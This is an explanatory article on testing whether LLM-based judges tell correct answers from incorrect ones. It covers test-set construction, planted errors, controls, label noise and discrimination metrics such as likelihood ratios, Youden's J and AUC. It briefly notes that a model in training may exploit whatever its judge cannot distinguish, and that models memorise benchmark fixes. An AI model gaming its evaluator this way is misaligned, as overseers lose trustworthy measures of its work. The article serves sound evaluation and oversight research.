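# Whether LLM-based evaluations tell correct answers from incorrect ones

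## What it means for an evaluation to discriminate

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that produce text, and for some years people have also used them to assess it. A model can grade an exam answer, compare two essays, check a proof or review a program. A judge is a language model asked to assess an answer that a person or another model wrote. Its verdict is its decision to accept or reject one answer, or to prefer one of two. Judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments in production systems.

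A judge helps to separate right answers from wrong ones only if its output changes with the correctness of the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to find flaws in summaries, and distinguished three abilities: producing an answer, telling whether an answer is right, and saying what is wrong with it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the use of models as judges its common name and its usual form of validation. They compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with human preferences and found agreement above 80%, about the rate at which people agreed with each other. The method was adopted quickly, and agreement with human labels remained the main measure. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also ran a small test on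 ten maths questions, in which GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. It made one of these errors on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately.

It matters in several settings whether judges can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Many benchmark scores consist of judges' verdicts, so a judge that responds to style will rank models by style. Developers also use verdicts as training rewards, as *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model in training may exploit whatever its judge cannot distinguish. Models are also used to supervise other models. Saunders and colleagues wanted critiques because people struggle to check difficult work unaided, and in such cases nobody has the right answer at hand to show that a judge accepts everything.

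### One question, six kinds of evaluation

Take the request "Write a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list". Program A sets a running maximum to the first number, then replaces it whenever a later number is larger. Program B does the same but starts at zero. It works on any list that contains a positive number, but for the list −3, −7 it returns 0 instead of −3. Program B is a near miss, an incorrect answer that differs from a correct one only in the detail that makes it wrong.

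| Form | What the judge receives | A possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on one answer | The request and program B | "Incorrect" |
| Choice between two | The request and both programs | "A" |
| Numerical score | The request and program B | "7 out of 10" |
| Rubric | Program B and four criteria: returns one number; right on lists with a positive number; right on lists of negative numbers; leaves the list unchanged | Three passes out of four, or 75% |
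| Critique | The request and program B | "The maximum starts at zero, so a list of negative numbers gives zero." |
| Argument for a side | Program B and an instruction to defend it | "The program visits every number and always keeps the larger one, so it returns the maximum." |

Real prompts are often this terse. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), a study of how models handle probabilities, the judge received a question, an expected answer and a response, and had to return "Correct" or "Incorrect". *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) had its judges return a single character, A or B, and repeated each comparison with the answers swapped and with the instructions reworded.

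The form of a judge's output limits what it can show. A score of 7 for program B means little without the same judge's score for program A. If both programs get a 7, the scores don't reflect the bug. A rubric, which combines a list of pass-or-fail criteria into a score, can hide a fatal fault in an average. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of models that check other judges' work, describes a stricter variant that returns "True" only when an answer meets every criterion. Program B fails under that rule. Asking the judge to pick the better of two answers avoids the need to interpret a score, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers.

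Critiques and arguments contain no decision, so a reader has to infer one. The instruction also sets an argument's conclusion before the model reads the program.

### Discrimination and what people mistake for it

Discrimination is the degree to which a judge's output, whether a verdict, a score or a remark in a review, differs between correct and incorrect answers. To observe it, one compares the judge's outputs for correct answers with its outputs for incorrect ones, using correctness labels obtained without the judge (ground truth). If the two sets of outputs look the same, the judge has no discrimination, however sensible each output may be. If they do not overlap, the output alone is enough to identify the correct answers. This is true even of a judge that rejects every correct answer and accepts every incorrect one, because its user can reverse the verdicts. Several numerical measures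 exist for the distance between the two sets.

Agreeing with human preferences is different from telling correct answers from incorrect ones, although the two overlap on easy questions. Tan and colleagues argue that on hard questions, crowd workers short of time may favour the longer or more plausible response over the correct one. Their benchmark, JudgeBench, therefore uses 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other is not. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences collected by Zheng and colleagues. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice at nearly the same rate, 84.1% and 84.9%. On JudgeBench, where random guessing would get about half the pairs right, Llama picked the correct response in 66.4% of pairs and Gemini in 96.4%. Their agreement with human preferences alone would not have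 predicted this gap.

Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only the surface form of responses, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge can therefore agree with many of the human votes without checking whether anything is true. This does not prove that the voters ignored content, since better answers may also have better formatting. Human preference is a fair standard when the aim is to please users, but it is a poor substitute for a correctness label.

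Consistency under repetition is easier to measure because it needs no labels, but it is also more misleading. A judge that always answers "correct" is perfectly consistent, yet it cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Norman and colleagues make the same point about a judge that always prefers the first response, and they found weaker forms of this bias in models that are in use. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, where the maximum is 1. But when each pair was shown in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time, Qwen picked one position 69% of the time and Gemini picked one about 62% of the time.

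A consistency test doesn't check whether a judge changes its verdict when it should. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking LLM judges whether claims went beyond what the scientific evidence supported, then making small edits to the claims. Some edits left the meaning alone, such as a change of word order or formatting. Others made the claim stronger or broader, for instance by deleting a "may". Human annotators, who did not know which sentence had been edited, decided which edits changed what was claimed. On average, the seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, and after only 21% of deleted hedges. These are subtle changes in one kind of judgement, and a judge that overlooks a missing "may" could still catch a wrong sum. Chen and colleagues also caution that a judge that changed its verdict after every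 edit would have perfect sensitivity but still be useless, so both rates are needed.

Agreement among several LLM judges is another kind of consistency. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three LLM judges agreed with each other on how comprehensive a legal analysis was far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But each LLM judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The annotators disagreed so much that their average is an unreliable standard, which may explain some of the weak correlation, but the LLM judges' agreement with each other is still not evidence that they were right.

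Zheng and colleagues list as an advantage of model judges that they give reasons as well as scores. But reasons persuade by being fluent and relevant, and they can be both when the conclusion is false. In the table above, every statement in the defence of program B about how the program works is accurate, but the conclusion is false. A model can just as easily write a persuasive critique of a correct answer. Saunders and colleagues "forced" their model to write a critique even when an answer was perfect, and they acknowledge that misleading critiques of good answers may look the same as sound critiques of poor ones.

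Saunders and colleagues' 2022 experiment also compared how well models can tell that an answer is bad with how well they can explain why. They drew two answers from a model and kept the one the model rated less likely to contain flaws. They then chose between two answers by keeping the one whose critique human readers found less severe. On summaries, the ratings picked better answers than the critiques did, and the difference stayed about the same as models grew. On six-digit addition, the critiques did better. Saunders and colleagues read the result on summaries as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they do not express. They also mention that the rating model may have recognised the writing style of careless authors and guessed. Models have advanced a great deal since, but Silva and colleagues still list unreliable and invented rationales among the weaknesses of model judges.

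### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians have a single quantity that covers all of these cases. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more often it appears when a claim is true than when the claim is false. Medicine uses it to interpret diagnostic tests: *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* explains it as how many times more likely a test result is in people with a disease than in people without it. For a remark in a code review, where the claim is that the program is wrong,

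likelihood ratio = share of wrong programs that get the remark ÷ share of right programs that get it.

A reader can use the likelihood ratio to work out how far to change their mind. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* explains that the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose that the remark "edge cases are not handled" appears in reviews of 60% of wrong programs and 55% of right ones, which makes it 1.09 times as likely for a wrong program as for a right one. Among 100 wrong and 100 right programs, 115 reviews would contain the remark, and 60 of those would be of wrong programs. The remark therefore raises the probability that a program is wrong from 50% to 52%. Its absence is hardly more useful. 40 wrong and 45 right programs would lack the remark, so its absence lowers the probability from 50% to 47%. If only one program in ten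 is wrong to begin with, the remark raises the probability from 10% to 10.8%.

A reader who sees only the reviews of wrong programs would get a very different impression, because the remark appears in most of them and is often true. That reader wouldn't know that it also appears in 55% of reviews of right programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states the general principle that the strength of evidence depends on the relative size of the likelihoods, not their absolute size. A remark that appeared in 6% of reviews of wrong programs and 5.5% of reviews of right ones would be equally weak evidence. If it appeared in 6% and 0.5% instead, the likelihood ratio would be 12, enough to raise the probability that a program is wrong from 50% to 92%. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*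 gives a rough guide in which a ratio between 1 and 2 is a minimal increase and one above 10 is large and often conclusive.

The same scheme applies to a judge's verdicts. When a judge accepts an answer, the ratio in favour of the answer being correct is the share of correct answers the judge accepts divided by the share of incorrect answers it accepts. A judge that always says "correct" accepts 100% of both, so its ratio is 1 and its verdict doesn't change the odds that an answer is correct. An essay at Read the Sequences, a site with Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning, describes a machine that beeps at winning lottery numbers and also at losing ones.

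Evidence that a model can produce equally well for either verdict has a ratio of 1 for the same reason. If a model will write a critique of any program on request, the existence of a critique is no sign of a bug. If it will defend any program equally well, the existence of a good defence is no sign of correctness. The content of a critique or defence may still discriminate. "Edge cases are not handled" fits almost any program, but "returns 0 for the list −3, −7" fits few, and anyone can check it by running the program.

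The ratio also makes the result of Chen and colleagues easier to use. Their judges changed the verdict after 31.9% of the edits that mattered and 5.5% of those that did not. On these averages, a changed verdict deserves attention because it has a ratio of about 5.8 in favour of a real change in the claim. An unchanged verdict is very weak evidence that the edit did not matter, since its ratio of 0.72 lowers a 50% probability that the edit mattered only to 42%.

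Weak evidence can add up, but slowly. Ratios multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that one remark doesn't make the next more likely among wrong programs or among right ones. Even then, it takes 27 remarks with a ratio of 1.09 each to move the odds from 1 to 1 to 10 to 1. Judges are not independent in this sense because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) analysed the errors of ten judges and estimated that even a unanimous vote provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

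A likelihood ratio is specific to a particular collection of answers. If most of the wrong programs resemble program B and fail only on unusual inputs, a remark about edge cases may separate them from the right ones. If they crash on every input, the same remark from the same judge may appear no more often for wrong programs than for right ones. Finding figures like the 60% and the 55% requires counting how often the remark appears for programs already known to be right or wrong, because they can't be inferred from its wording.

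## Building a test set of correct and incorrect answers

Building the test set takes six steps: defining "correct", labeling the answers without using the LLM judge being tested, gathering correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, making the two groups alike in everything except correctness, adding controls, and setting part of the test set aside. A mistake at any step can make the judge look better or worse than it is.

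### Defining "correct" and labelling the answers

The definition comes first because the labels and the judge's instructions must both follow it. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested judges on model-written answers based on a set of source passages. Their labels marked whether an answer repeated one planted false claim, but they told the judges to flag any factual error. A human review of 25 flags that counted as false alarms under these labels found no genuine false alarms. Some of the answers contained other real errors, some were mislabeled, and the rest were unclear.

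A model can also reach the right result through a faulty process. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, studied agents (models that act through software) that look up patients and place orders in a test copy of a hospital record system. Ghafouri deleted a laboratory check that should have come before the order from 38 runs. All 38 still passed the benchmark's grader because the order had not changed. Ghafouri therefore counted a run as correct only if it passed both this grader and a stricter program that checked each step.

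One can label programs as correct or incorrect by running tests. In *CodeJudge-Eval*, an early benchmark of models as judges of code, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this and dropped problems with few tests, because a faulty program might pass them all. For mathematics, software can check whether two expressions are equal. *SLMJury* (2026) used such a checker and found that judges sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition problems because of unusual notation, which the checker handled. If a model similar to the judge had labelled the solutions instead, it might have made the same mistake, and the judge's error would have been counted as a correct judgment.

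Experts' answers need checking too before they are used as labels. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) wanted to test LLM judges of clinical notes that software drafts from recorded consultations. They compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the matching transcripts. Every note contained at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. They therefore extracted a list of facts from each transcript and corrected the notes to match. To check the extraction, they ran it on consultations they had written themselves, where it recovered 646 of 650 known facts.

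### Where the incorrect answers come from

Correct and incorrect answers should respond to the same questions. Otherwise the correct ones may come mostly from easy questions, and a judge can score well by telling easy questions from hard ones. The proportions also matter, because a judge that always gives the most common answer scores well on a lopsided test set. Fewer than 10% of the programs in CodeJudge-Eval were correct. In its simplest version, a judge had to choose between "correct", "does not compile" and "has other errors". Always choosing the most common option gave an accuracy of 81.18%, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long since replaced by newer models, scored 84.30% and 80.11%. JudgeBench avoids this problem by pairing each correct response with an incorrect one.

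There are four common sources of incorrect answers:

| Source | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors by the model whose answers the judge will assess | How the judge handles the mistakes it will meet in use | Someone has to find and label each error |
| Errors planted in correct answers | Which kinds of error the judge catches | The errors may be unrealistic, or not errors at all |
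| Near misses | How small a decisive difference the judge can detect | They are hard to verify and may be rare in practice |
| Answers to another question | Whether the judge notices that an answer is off topic | Almost any judge passes |

Natural errors are the best guide to how a judge will perform in use, because it will accept the same share of them later as long as the questions and the answering model stay the same. But nobody controls which kinds of error occur. A dangerous error may appear only twice in a thousand answers, too rarely to measure how often the judge accepts it.

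Researchers can make incorrect answers by planting errors in correct ones. Ghafouri made 416 faulty runs, each by adding one fault to a copy of a correct run. Some faults multiplied or divided a dose by ten, others switched to another patient's record, and others deleted a required step. Ghafouri knew the type and place of every fault, so the study could report detection separately for each of eight types.

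Results on planted errors may not carry over to real ones. When Fox and colleagues added false content to notes or altered existing content, their best single-prompt judge scored the faulty note below its correct version in 93.9% of pairs, with ties counting half. On an outside collection of errors labelled by physicians, the same judge's figure was 82.7%. Some of this gap may be because the task was harder, since the outside texts came without transcripts. In radiology, *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on planted errors and on errors that experts had marked in reports. The judges found most of the planted false findings but undercounted planted omissions. On the expert-marked reports, most judges overestimated the number of errors when there were fewer than six and underestimated it when there were more.

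An attempt to plant an error can also fail. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Clinical notes repeat information, so the fact often survived elsewhere in the note, and some notes no longer read naturally after the edit. The successful removals therefore overrepresent facts that a note states only once. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used a model to check that each planted medical error was of the intended type, could plausibly change a diagnosis or treatment, and fitted the surrounding text. It supplemented this with checks by code and a review by clinicians.

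Selvam and Ghosh produced errors that are both known and natural in style by altering the sources instead of the answers. One passage stated that attendance at women's professional basketball games had risen by 48%. They changed the figure to 35% and asked models to answer from the altered passage. A model that relied on it wrote a fluent answer in its own style, with a known error that a judge could detect by comparing the answer with the original passage. The answers still need labels, because only 437 of 897 simply asserted the planted claim. In other cases, the models refused, gave both versions or avoided the claim.

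Near misses can be natural or planted. A beginner might write Program B, which fails on lists of negative numbers, by mistake, or a tester might write it deliberately. To reject it for the right reason, a judge has to work out what the program does with such a list. An answer to a different question, such as a program that sorts names, is much easier to reject, because the judge only has to notice that it has nothing to do with finding the largest number.

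Easy incorrect answers can therefore greatly inflate a judge's measured accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 2% of off-topic answers and 60% of near misses. On a test set that is half correct answers and half off-topic ones, its accuracy is 94%. If near misses replace the off-topic answers, its accuracy falls to 65%. If the incorrect answers are an equal mixture of the two kinds, its accuracy is 79.5%. All three figures are correct, but a reader needs to know the mixture to interpret them.

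### Why both answers should have the same author

The easiest way to get a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question is to take the correct one from a strong model and the incorrect one from a weak model, but the two answers will then also differ in vocabulary, layout, length and confidence. A judge can pick the correct answer every time by recognising the strong model's style, without checking either answer. Such a judge will miss the strong model's mistakes, because they are written in the same style as its correct answers.

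One way to build the test set is to sample one model many times on each question and keep one correct and one incorrect answer. This excludes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so the test set loses the easiest and hardest cases.

Selvam and Ghosh found large differences between the models that wrote the answers. Given the same altered passages, xAI's Grok 4.3 refused or declared the evidence insufficient in 24.7% of its answers, compared with 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. All three judges did worst on Grok's answers. To test whether judges are more lenient toward their own model's mistakes, Selvam and Ghosh compared different judges' verdicts on the same answer. Comparing verdicts on different models' answers would have confused leniency with differences in how the models answer. Judges caught planted errors in their own model's answers 0.5 percentage points less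 often than the other two judges did, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Correct and incorrect answers from the same model can still differ in style. For instance, a model may write longer answers to questions it has difficulty with. One can test for such differences with a predictor that uses only surface features, as Chen and colleagues did with human votes. If length and formatting alone separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones, the test set needs rebalancing.

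Planting an error can leave a contradiction that gives it away. When Ghafouri changed a dose in an order, the agent's final message still gave the old dose. A judge could have caught the mismatch without knowing any medicine, so Ghafouri changed the message too. In the radiology study, GPT-4.1 planted the errors but showed no particular advantage in detecting them.

### Controls

The basic control is to also show the judge the correct version of every faulty answer, in case it objects to everything. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses the same kind of control in a study of shopping and reading assistants. It tests whether a model notices that a user's request rests on a false or missing premise, not whether it can grade answers, but the design carries over directly.

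For each pair, a model wrote a request that the assistant could fulfil from the user's history and a catalogue, then wrote a second version that introduced one flaw and kept most of the wording. In one pair, the user asks about a book "published by The New Press", which the catalogue confirms, and the flawed version names Harvard University Press instead. In another, the user wants a weight bench that holds at least 500 pounds. The flawed version asks only that it support "my weight and the plates", which doesn't determine which bench to choose. A model from a different company reviewed each pair to reduce the influence of any one model's habits.

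For the control, Chen, Wu and Chang gave 11 models 400 pairs of clean and corrupted requests, which produced 4,400 responses to each type. Objections appeared in 2,176 of the responses to corrupted requests (49.45%) and 24 of the responses to clean ones (0.55%).

The clean requests are needed to interpret the 49.45% objection rate on corrupted requests. A model that objected to half of all requests at random would have about the same rate, but it would also object to about 2,200 clean requests. There were only 24 such false alarms, which rules out both random objections and a general tendency to object. An objection was about 91 times as likely for a corrupted request as for a clean one, so it is strong evidence of a flaw. The absence of an objection is much weaker evidence that a request is sound. If half of all requests were flawed, a request that drew no objection would still have a 34%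 chance of being flawed.

The clean requests are tidy because a model wrote each one to fit the catalogue, and real users' valid requests may cause more false alarms. The models also weren't asked to look for flaws, and a judge told to find errors may object more readily. The detection rate also depends on the mix of flaws. On the full benchmark of 4,623 corrupted requests, the models detected 76.8% of those that relied on information missing from the catalogue or the available data, but only 10% of those too vague to answer.

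Ghafouri's control gave the opposite result. Judges given only the task and the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and almost the same share of the faulty ones, so their flags did not distinguish between the two. When a fault left the final answer unchanged, the judge could not have told the two versions apart, because it received identical text for both. Such cases are useful for checking the test itself, because if a judge appears to detect an error that is absent from the text it was given, something else in the material is revealing the label.

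Another kind of control is a harmless edit. Ghafouri made 60 of these, by reordering fields or adding a trailing zero to a number, to detect judges that react to any sign of editing. The planted errors and the harmless edits should go through the same process, or the judge may tell them apart by traces of the different processes.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

Much of this work can be automated. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that has a model alter answers from a benchmark. One alteration makes an answer clearly break the grading criteria, so the judge should reverse its verdict. Others change the spacing and indentation, paraphrase the text, or change its length, and the verdict should stay the same. The tool also submits identical copies to check how stable the judge is,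 and generates new answers for each level of a grading scale. In transcripts of agents at work, it edits the agent's messages to add or remove a violation.

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on four benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet for the agent transcripts. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. On FORTRESS, which covers misuse that threatens public safety, the judges averaged 83% on identical copies but only 50% on answers rewritten to reverse the verdict. On HarmBench, which covers harmful content, the averages were 68% and 63%, respectively.

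They also conclude that changes of layout do more damage than changes of meaning, but the evidence for this is weaker. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges averaged between 35% and 52.5% on the three layout changes and only 37.5% on identical copies. They were inconsistent even when nothing had changed, so layout can't account for most of the failures. The samples are also small. Most tests on FORTRESS used ten answers, and a judge that gets seven out of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

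On the agent transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same overall accuracy, 81.3%, but made different errors. Opus missed 5 of the 16 transcripts with a violation and wrongly flagged 1 of the 16 without one. Gemini missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4. Gemini would therefore have scored higher on a test set containing only transcripts with violations, and Opus would have scored higher on one containing none.

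The main risk of machine-made alterations is that the label no longer fits the answer. If a model fails to introduce the intended violation, a judge that correctly finds nothing wrong will count as mistaken. In this study GPT-4o mini altered the benchmark answers and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. When Gemini returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked its own work. Human reviewers accepted the altered answers on three of the benchmarks without changes, but they edited 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that were supposed to contain violations. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety training of GPT-4o, which made the alterations. A model that avoids writing harmful material is an unreliable source of examples of it. However, reviewers also wanted the transcripts to be realistic, so their edits don't mean that all 14 labels were wrong.

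### Setting part of the collection aside

Rewriting a judge's instructions after looking at its mistakes will improve its score on those answers, so an unbiased estimate requires answers that were not used in the tuning. Fox and colleagues used software to search for better prompts. Before the main search, they set aside 151 pairs from 47 consultations and let the software learn only from the other consultations.

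They split the material by consultation because several pairs could share one transcript and one correct note. If such pairs had been spread across the tuning and reserved parts, details of the shared transcript could have shaped the prompt during tuning and raised its score on the reserved part. A test set of programs should likewise keep all answers to one problem in the same part.

Publication creates a similar problem on a larger scale. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems in which a model must fix a fault described in a public code repository. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Given a short phrase from one problem statement, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix. A judge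 that has memorized the official solutions will do better on such a test set than on new problems, so part of the set is worth keeping private.

### When the labels are wrong

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found errors in the benchmark's ground truth. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all of a set of hidden tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. For example, one test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out.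 One description mentioned a single fault, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a model kept failing them, so they are not a random sample. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, the flawed ones among the 138 would make up about 16% of the benchmark. A correct fix that fails a flawed problem's tests is labeled "incorrect", so a judge that accepts it is scored as making a false acceptance.

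A small calculation shows how much this matters. Take 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and suppose that 5% of the labels on each side are wrong. A perfect judge will disagree with exactly those 50 labels, so its measured accuracy is 95%. It appears to accept 5% of incorrect answers although it accepts none. For a judge whose true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of wrong labels,

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*,

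provided the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. A judge with a true accuracy of 90% would then measure 86%. A judge that scored 98% on this test set would be a reason for suspicion, because it could do so only by agreeing with many of the wrong labels. It might share the blind spots of whatever produced them, or it might have memorised them. OpenAI noticed something of this kind when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible to solve.

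Wrong labels distort the results more when incorrect answers are rare. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 answers are correct and 100 are incorrect, and that 5% of each kind are again mislabeled. The group labeled incorrect then contains 95 incorrect answers and 45 correct ones. A perfect judge accepts those 45, so it appears to accept 32% of incorrect answers, even though its measured accuracy is still 95%.

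A review for wrong labels should cover the cases in which the judge disagrees with the label and a random sample of those in which it agrees. Reviewing only the disagreements is efficient, but it misses every case in which the judge makes the same mistake as the label. OpenAI's audit had a similar gap. It selected problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and to miss tests that were too lenient. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, and found both kinds. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the reviewing engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

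## Measuring discrimination

Two proportions describe how a judge's accept-or-reject verdicts relate to correctness:

true acceptance rate = correct answers accepted ÷ all correct answers,

false acceptance rate = incorrect answers accepted ÷ all incorrect answers.

If a judge accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, its verdicts don't discriminate between them. Most of the usual summary measures combine the two acceptance rates, and which of two judges scores better can depend on the measure.

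Suppose a test set contains 900 correct answers and 100 incorrect ones. Judge A accepts all 1,000. Judge B accepts 765 of the correct answers and 20 of the incorrect ones.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate | 100% | 85% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 84.5% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.65 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 82.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.43 |

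### Why the less accurate judge is the informative one

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. Judge A scores higher on it because nine answers in ten are correct. Judge B catches 80 incorrect answers that Judge A misses, but it also rejects 135 correct ones that Judge A accepts, so 55 fewer of its verdicts match the labels. With the same error rates, Judge B would be more accurate if more than about 16% of the answers were incorrect.

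When Judge A accepts an answer, the probability that it is correct stays at 90%. When Judge B accepts one, the probability rises to 97.5% (765 of 785), and when Judge B rejects one, it falls to 63% (135 of 215). Only 37% of the answers Judge B rejects are wrong, but a person who rechecks just those 215 answers will find 80 of the 100 errors, and would have to read about 800 answers in random order to find as many. Discarding all the rejected answers without rechecking them would remove those 80 errors but also lose 135 correct answers.

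Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, is the difference between the two rates. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones, and it contains the same information:

J = true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate,

balanced accuracy = (true acceptance rate + 1 − false acceptance rate) ÷ 2 = (1 + J) ÷ 2.

A judge that cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones has a Youden's J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever share of the answers is correct. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that gets every verdict wrong has a J of −1.

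Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend these two measures for choosing a judge that will compare models. Their argument is a short piece of algebra. If a share *x* of a model's answers is correct, the judge will accept a share

*y* = true acceptance rate × *x* + false acceptance rate × (1 − *x*).

The difference between two models' accepted shares is therefore J times the true difference. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 80%, Judge B would accept 78.5% of the first model's answers and 72% of the second's, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.5. Judge A would accept 100% of both models' answers, so the gap disappears. This assumes that the judge has the same two rates for both models, which is false if it is more lenient toward one model's style. A user who knows those rates can also invert the formula to correct a measured success rate.

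Collot and colleagues also describe a real choice between two judges that look for safety violations, both tested on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless responses. The other caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). The first is the better choice for comparing models, though a team that has to investigate every flag might still prefer the second, which raised 69 false alarms instead of 133. Both rates are worth reporting next to any summary score, because no single number can show which judge suits a given use.

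The F1 score, common in machine learning, is less suitable. It combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. It ignores correct rejections, so the ranking of judges can depend on which class is treated as positive. When "correct" is the positive class, Judge A scores 0.95 and Judge B 0.91. When "incorrect" is the positive class, Judge A scores 0 and Judge B 0.51.

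Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for the amount expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Judge B accepts 78.5% of all answers, and 90% of all answers are correct. If its verdicts were unrelated to the labels, they would match the labels in 0.785 × 0.9 + 0.215 × 0.1 = 72.8% of cases. Its kappa is therefore (0.845 − 0.728) ÷ (1 − 0.728) = 0.43. Judge A's kappa of 0 shows that it does not discriminate, but kappa also depends on the proportion of correct answers. Judge B's kappa would be 0.65 with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and 0.08 with 1% incorrect answers. Kappa values from test sets with different proportions of correct answers are therefore not comparable. Kappa is better suited to its original purpose of describing agreement between two raters when neither is the standard of truth.

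### Separating discrimination from the cut-off

Many verdicts come from applying a cut-off to a score. Suppose Judge C scores the same 1,000 answers from 7 to 10. The last three columns show the results of using each score in turn as the minimum for acceptance.

| Score | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 450 | 5 | 50% | 5% | 0.45 |
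| 9 | 315 | 15 | 85% | 20% | 0.65 |
| 8 | 90 | 40 | 95% | 60% | 0.35 |
| 7 | 45 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Judge C accepts every answer with a cut-off of 7, as Judge A does, but has the same rates as Judge B with a cut-off of 9. Its scores are lenient but contain a good deal of information about correctness, and a higher cut-off recovers much of it.

AUC measures the discrimination of the scores without any cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

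AUC = P(correct answer scores higher) + ½ P(tie).

Pairing each of the 900 correct answers with each of the 100 incorrect ones gives 90,000 pairs. Judge C scores the correct answer higher in 79.5% of these pairs and gives a tie in 13.75%. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 0.864. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate at every possible cut-off. J is the curve's height above the diagonal. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy, so Judge B's AUC is 0.825. Reducing Judge C's scores to verdicts therefore lowers the AUC from 0.864 to 0.825.

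Changing the cut-off usually doesn't help a judge with an AUC of 0.5. If its scores are distributed the same way for correct and incorrect answers, every cut-off accepts equal shares of both, and a stricter one just rejects more of each. The exception is a judge that gives incorrect answers both its highest and its lowest scores, with the correct ones in between. Its AUC can also be 0.5, but a cut-off would help a little. A plot of the two sets of scores would show this pattern.

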